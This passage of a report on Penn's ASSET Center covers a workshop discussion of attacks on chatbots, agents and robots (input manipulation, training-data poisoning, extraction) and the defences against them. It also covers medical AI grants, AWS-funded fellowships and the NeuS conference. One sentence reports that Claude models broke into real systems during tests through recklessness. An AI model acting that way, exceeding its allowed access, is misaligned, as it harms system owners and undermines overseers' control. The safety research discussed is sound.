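Those tests also have to resemble the conditions of use, so distribution shift is a problem here too. Error rates add up across components. If a machine has ten learned components and each is wrong at most 1% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. A proof about the ordinary software around them may assume that all ten are correct.

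*Falsification* is a middle course in which engineers search for the unusual cases that break a system, though finding none doesn't prove that the system is safe. An SLES project at the University of Virginia does this for self-driving software, using rare but realistic scenarios, and then improves the software so that the failure doesn't recur. Vardi's title, which ended "From Verification to Falsification", suggests he had a similar shift in mind.

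A worst-case guarantee is probably worth the effort when the inputs are few, the rule is easy to state and one failure is intolerable. ACAS Xu meets these conditions, but very little of what a household robot does meets them. Accident records would be the best test of this judgement. If most failures happened outside the conditions that engineers had verified, more proofs about those conditions would not have helped. Proof would have been worth the effort if most failures were rare cases within a range that engineers had only sampled.

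### From chatbots to agents and robots

Durrett's group discussed adversaries, which the SLES programme had excluded from its scope. It considered attacks that manipulate a model through its input, corrupt its training data, or extract private data or the model's own parameters. Participants thought researchers had studied some of these attacks well for chatbots, but had neglected models that use tools or control robots. They were especially concerned about corrupted training data.

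They listed defences including red teaming, training on attacks, formal bounds on a model's behaviour, and pipelines that limit the damage when a model fails. They found formal bounds attractive but thought strong ones were hard to achieve for language models, though this was before BEAVER.

Defences that inspect text will probably transfer badly from chatbots to agents and robots. A chatbot produces only text, but an agent also operates other software, and a robot moves objects. An instruction to pour water reads the same in a laboratory and in a patient's home. Containment should transfer better, because it limits what the system can do even after an attack succeeds. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it. Robey's poster title, "Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots", suggests that at least chatbots' weaknesses carry over to robots.

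Interpretability could help both defenders and attackers, since both can use knowledge of which internal parts of a model produce harmful behaviour. There were also new questions about groups of agents, such as whether several agents that check one another might resist an attack better than one, or whether an erroneous agent might persuade the rest. Agents that arrange meetings for different users have conflicting interests even without an attacker. Participants also wondered whether models that reason at length, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, would be easier or harder to attack.

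Researchers could compare defences by testing one model, with the same protection, as a chatbot, an agent with tools and the controller of a simulated robot, and measuring how often attacks succeed in each role. Durrett's group saw the lack of benchmarks as a major gap, and asked whether teams without a particular robot could share simulators.

The group also asked whether anyone could guarantee that an agent's calls to other software were safe, but it was mainly thinking of malicious use. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real systems during tests because of a misconfigured internet connection and their own recklessness, a problem that defences against attackers would not have solved.

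### After the workshop

Participants argued that AI companies give safety lower priority because it is hard to profit from, and that governments should therefore fund academics to study it. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Their claim about companies now looks too simple. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR, and a month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced places for four outside groups. But commercial interests still limit what outsiders can publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

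SLES made a second round of awards before the workshop. *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, a page on CPS-VO, a site for researchers in cyber-physical systems, lists two projects that run from October 2024 to September 2027. One, at Purdue, is about finding and repairing faults in self-driving vehicles. The other, at Georgia Tech, combines learning methods that use a model of the environment with methods that don't. According to its CPS-VO abstract, it draws on control theory and formal methods, as the programme's projects usually do. The round was probably larger, because the lightning talks included grantees from six universities that were not in the first round.

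There is no firm evidence of new awards since then. The grant-listing site FindGrants has an NSF award whose number suggests it dates from 2026. But its abstract matches that of *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a first-round project at Nebraska and Augusta, so it is more likely a transfer between universities than new funding. NSF has archived the programme, and its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page shows no later call for proposals.

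It is also unclear whether any funder acted on the workshop's report. In DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a university research programme that covers interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Its founders, too, argue that companies neglect important problems, in this case ones that matter to national security. But DARPA credits the programme's 15 research challenges to experts from industry and government and does not mention the Penn workshop.

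NSF also asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to hold a meeting in April 2026 on research priorities for protecting AI systems. The notice for the National Academies' *Securing AI systems* covers many of the same topics as Durrett's group. George Pappas of Penn, who took part in the workshop, chaired the committee behind another Academies project, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Shared topics and people are common in a field this small, so they are weak evidence that the workshop's report had any influence.

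## Meetings with medicine, industry and other universities

The NSF workshop was by invitation only. Most of the ASSET Center's other large meetings were mainly for people at Penn, and only one, a conference in May 2025, was open to papers from researchers everywhere.

| Date | Meeting | Who could attend | Evidence that it took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2023 | Symposium on AI for health care | Members of the Penn community; one panel also on Zoom | Advance notice only |
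| 20 September 2024 | Research mixer | New and current students, especially new PhD students | Advance notice only |
| 28–30 May 2025 | NeuS, a conference on neurosymbolic systems | Researchers anywhere could submit papers | Published proceedings |
| September 2025 | AI Research Mixer | Members of the Penn community | Recording |
| 17 April 2026 | AI in Medicine symposium | People who registered; no stated restriction | Advance notices only |
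| 11 September 2026 | Symposium with Amazon Web Services | People who registered; no stated restriction | Advance notice only |

### Medicine

The center had planned workshops at the Perelman School of Medicine, Penn's medical school. Penn seems to have published no notices for them, and the plan probably turned into grants and a symposium.

The center and the medical school's Institute for Biomedical Informatics (IBI) first offered grants of $100,000 a year to teams that combined engineers or statisticians with doctors. According to the ASSET Center, a committee from both schools chose seven of 18 applications, judging them partly on clinical relevance. One team wanted to find out which monitor readings matter most while doctors resuscitate a premature baby.

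The symposium of 6 October 2023 was largely a progress meeting for these grants. Penn Engineering's *ASSET/IBI Symposium on Trustworthy AI for Health Care* lists seven talks by Penn teams that closely match the seven projects. Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford was to give the keynote, on creating and evaluating ethical AI for health decisions. The day was to end with a panel on getting research into practice, made up of two executives from Penn's health system and officials from three federal funders, including ARPA-H, which backs ambitious health research.

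A year later, ARPA-H gave Penn's engineering and medical schools $7 million over four years for AI that helps doctors predict how patients will respond to treatment. Alur leads the work, which starts with breast cancer, heart attacks and sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Penn Researchers Seek to Develop More Accurate, Transparent AI Systems* (2024). Nothing on record connects the funding to the symposium, although an ARPA-H director was due on the panel and one of the seven projects was about breast cancer.

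A second round of grants funded six projects. In the ASSET Center's announcement, Alur argued for mixed teams, saying that machine-learning researchers who don't know medicine build tools that are no use in a clinic, while medical researchers run into problems of explanation and trust. One of the six projects started from the problem that surgeons were ignoring AI assistants' warnings because the assistants gave no reasons for them.

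Mark Yatskar, a computer scientist, and James Gee, a radiologist, worked on distribution shift in X-rays, which can make a system fail if it relies on something incidental, like the hospital's label in the earlier cancer example. They planned to use a *concept bottleneck*, a system that first scores the X-ray on a list of findings a doctor would recognise and then bases its diagnosis on those scores alone. In their version, a language model helps draw up the list from sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers.

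Suppose the list has two findings, a cloudy patch in the lung and an enlarged heart, each scored from 0 to 1, and the system rates the evidence for pneumonia as

3 × (cloudy patch) − 1 × (enlarged heart).

An X-ray that scores 0.9 for the patch and 0.2 for the heart gets a rating of 2.5. If a radiologist sees that the "patch" is only a fold of skin, she can set that score to 0, and the rating drops to −0.2. The hospital's label isn't in the formula, so the last step can't use it. But the first step is still a neural network, and it may have learned to give a high score for a cloudy patch whenever the label is present. A bottleneck makes this kind of error easier to find but doesn't rule it out.

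The center announced another health-care symposium for 25 April 2025, with a keynote by Bradley Malin of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. It almost certainly did not take place. In December 2025, the ASSET Center's *Penn ASSET/IBI Symposium on Trustworthy AI for Health Care* page still read "Registration to come…" and reused the 2023 description, including the phrase "a new Penn Engineering center". By September 2025, the website menu on the center's *NeuS’25* page listed that year's other large meetings but not this one.

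Malin was again named as the keynote speaker for the AI in Medicine symposium of 17 April 2026, so the center probably postponed the meeting by a year. (Penn AI's notice places him at Penn, apparently by mistake, since Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Bradley Malin, PhD* lists him at Vanderbilt.) The ASSET Center's *AI in Medicine Symposium* listing names five sponsors, including ASSET and IBI. The programme was to include a keynote on health monitoring and data privacy, short talks on research at the five centers, presentations by Penn teams from engineering and medicine, and talks on the data that Penn can offer AI researchers, a topic the 2023 programme had left out.

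The symposium was ASSET's main contribution to AI Month, a programme of events across the university each April. Alur told The Daily Pennsylvanian that it would focus on the "social responsibility aspect" of AI, and that he hoped the month's events would draw students into AI research. The 2026 AI Month was the third, and the Warren Center's *2025 AI Month at Penn* (2025) lists the previous year's events, including a workshop on AI governance. Unlike AI Month, the health-care symposium is not annual, and has had at most two known editions, 30 months apart.

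### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has paid for four groups of doctoral students at the center. The first gift was $700,000 for 10 students, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon provides gift to 10 Penn engineering PhD students*. AWS gave the same again in 2024. Computational Social Listening Lab's *Penn Engineering PhD Students Receive Amazon Funding to Advance Trustworthy AI* (2024) dates that gift to April. In 2025 and 2026, AWS gave $840,000 each year for 12 students. Each gift provided $70,000 per student, and the four total $3.08 million for 44 students.

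AWS sells AI and is paying for research into whether people should trust AI, which is an obvious cause for worry. The ASSET Center's *Penn Engineering Ph.D. Students Receive Funding from Amazon to Advance Trustworthy AI*, on the second round of funding, explains that Penn faculty nominated students and a center committee chose the recipients "with input from the AWS team". Two of the professors whose students won awards, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, were also Amazon Scholars, academics who work for the company alongside their university posts.

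AWS had a more direct effect in 2025. Alur said in the ASSET Center's announcement that the two extra places came from the interest of AWS's Automated Reasoning group and had "a specific focus on research at the intersection of logical reasoning and AI". The sponsor therefore openly shaped the agenda for 2 of the 12 places. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because Alur might well have wanted those two students anyway. His own field, formal verification, overlaps heavily with automated reasoning, which uses software to prove things.

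The fellows' projects suggest that AWS gives the center considerable freedom over what its fellows study. In the second round, Stephanie Wang was studying how the algorithms behind social-media feeds affect people's behaviour, an uncomfortable topic for the technology industry, and Jiahui Lei was working on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, which has little to do with trust. According to the ASSET Center, the 2026 fellows include three who work on measuring a model's uncertainty and two whose work has applications in medicine.

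Four of the 2026 projects would clearly be useful to a cloud company. Marcus Min tests AI agents on hard coding and theorem-proving tasks, and Yao Tang builds agents that operate websites and coding platforms. Honam Wong shrinks large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run and pass difficult questions back to the large model. Zixuan Yi combines database queries with language models. These are also popular topics in computer science, so students might have chosen them without Amazon's involvement.

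None of the 44 project summaries mentions a test of Amazon's own products. One would expect a sponsor's influence to show there, but the omission is weak evidence of pressure because few doctoral students anywhere audit a named company. A list of the proposals that the committee turned down, with AWS's comments on them, would be much more informative.

The programme for the ASSET Center's *AWS ASSET Trustworthy AI Symposium* on 11 September 2026 gave AWS staff 90 of the 330 minutes of talks. Byron Cook, a vice president and distinguished scientist at AWS, had an hour for a keynote, and Lingbo Mo, an applied scientist there, had half an hour. Penn faculty and the AWS-funded fellows had two hours each. Students and postdocs without AWS funding could show posters in the second of two sessions.

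The programme gives no title for Cook's keynote, but the choice of speaker fits the two extra places of 2025. Cook's subject is automated reasoning. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), the interviewer recalls an earlier conversation with Cook about proving that software is correct instead of only testing it, before turning to verifying what AI systems produce. An audience at Penn would have recognised the theme from Singh's seminar that January. No account written after the symposium seems to be public, so it isn't certain that Cook spoke.

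### A conference on neurosymbolic systems

NeuS, the International Conference on Neuro-symbolic Systems, brought far more outside research to Penn than the symposia did. Its second edition was held there on 28–30 May 2025, with Alur and George Pappas as general chairs. *2nd International Conference on Neuro-symbolic Systems* (NeuS, 2025) invited new research, tutorials and descriptions of unsolved practical problems. The proceedings, *International Conference on Neuro-symbolic Systems* (Proceedings of Machine Learning Research), contain 40 papers, only a few of them by Penn researchers.

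The draft programme for the *2nd International Conference on Neuro-symbolic Systems* (NeuS) lists two keynote speakers, Claire Tomlin and Sriram Rajamani. Rajamani, of Microsoft Research, planned to talk about software projects that are too large for a language model to handle alone. His group combines the model with static analysis, which examines code without running it.

In one of the papers, *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined whether a neural network would be easier to verify if logic gates replaced the usual multiplications. A logic gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. An AND gate, for instance, returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. Two inputs can combine in four ways, and a gate can return either value for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. The wiring between gates is random and fixed. Training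 adjusts a weighted mixture of all 16 gates at each position, and afterwards each position keeps just one.

The last layer picks the class with the most output gates returning 1. Suppose a network sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks, with 25 output gates for each. If 15 of the "good" gates and 10 of the "bad" gates return 1, the network answers "good" with a confidence of 15/(15 + 10) = 0.6.

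The researchers wanted to prove that such a network is fair. Take any two applicants x and x′ who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and match in everything else. The network f is fair above a confidence threshold κ if, for every such pair,

conf(f(x)) > κ implies f(x) = f(x′).

This property covers every possible pair of applicants, including people who are not in any dataset, whereas local robustness, the property in the stop-sign example, concerns changes to one photograph.

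To check it, Kresse and colleagues wrote two copies of the network as a single logical formula. They added the conditions that the two applicants match except in the sensitive attribute, that the first decision has a confidence above κ, and that the two decisions differ. They gave the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. If the solver finds a solution, it describes two specific people whom the network treats differently. If the solver shows that there is no solution, the network is fair in this sense. They repeated the search with different values of κ to find roughly the lowest one at which the proof succeeds.

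They tested networks with three layers of up to about 300 gates on five tasks, using data on credit, income, law students and criminal defendants. Within an eight-hour limit, they found the threshold for every network except the German credit ones with more than 100 gates per layer. Each query took under 10 seconds for two example networks, one small and one large. The small one, a credit network, passed for age at every threshold, so changing an applicant's age alone never changed its decision.

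That is an impressive result for a network that scores people on a dozen or so facts. It is less reassuring for borderline applicants, whose decisions may fall below κ, where the proof does not apply. The definition also misses indirect discrimination. If an applicant's postcode largely reveals their ethnicity, a network can penalise the postcode and still pass, because the test changes only the recorded ethnicity. Networks with a few hundred gates per layer are also far smaller than language models.

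DARPA gave $100,000 to each of five papers from the conference, according to UVA Engineering's *CS faculty and students won DARPA disruptive idea award* (2025). The call was for ideas that could overturn conventional wisdom about AI, even if the experiments were immature. A University of Virginia team won for models that resemble image generators and respect physical and safety constraints. UT Austin's *Atlas Wang and Peihao Wang Receive DARPA Disruptive Idea Paper Award* reports another award, for a theory of how ordinary neural-network training can discover symbolic structure.

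People from two of Penn's funders also wrote papers for the conference. Alvaro Velasquez of DARPA, a member of the steering committee, co-wrote two of the papers, and so did Stefano Soatto, the AWS vice president who had welcomed the first two rounds of student funding. One of Soatto's co-authors was Pratik Chaudhari of Penn. Co-writing papers is normal in research, but it probably gives a company more influence over what a professor works on than advice about fellowships does.

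The next edition of the conference moved from Philadelphia to the University of Southern California, where it was scheduled for 16–18 June 2026 alongside a conference on learning and control (NeuS, *3rd International Conference on Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, 2026). Cohen (2026) reported afterwards in *USC Brings the World’s Control and AI Researchers to Campus* that the two meetings drew hundreds of researchers.

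### The AI Research Mixer

The mixer is for Penn's own researchers. The earliest one on record was small. ASSET and the Warren Center, a Penn center for research on networks and data, planned it for the afternoon of 20 September 2024 to show students, especially new PhD students, what AI research the faculty were doing. The ASSET Center's *ASSET & Warren Center Research Mixer* lists 13 short faculty talks and 17 posters. Roth was to ask what makes predictions trustworthy, and Eric Wong's talk was titled "Convincing Experts to (not) Trust ML Models".

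The 2025 mixer lasted a full day and had five hosts, including Penn AI and the arts and sciences school's Data Driven Discovery Initiative. The initiative's *AI Research Mixer* (2025) invited everyone at Penn interested in AI. Afterwards, the Warren Center's *Weekly Media Update* (2025) reported 13 faculty talks, over 30 posters and a keynote by Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research, a Penn graduate. The programme had listed 14 talks and 40 posters, so a few presenters probably dropped out.

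At Penn Engineering's *AI Research Mixer 2025*, Vaughan was to discuss whether generative AI can deepen people's own thinking, and "appropriate reliance", or how people can trust a system as much as it deserves and no more. Among the other speakers, Kevin Werbach of the business school was to discuss what AI risk management could learn from bank supervision, and Greg Bowman of the medical school was to talk about drugs for proteins that seem to have nowhere for a drug to bind. One student poster was about testing defences against covert misuse, a problem close to the one in Wong's impossibility result.

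Penn does not appear to have announced a mixer for 2026. The AWS symposium may have taken its place, since it was also held in September in Amy Gutmann Hall, with faculty talks and student posters.
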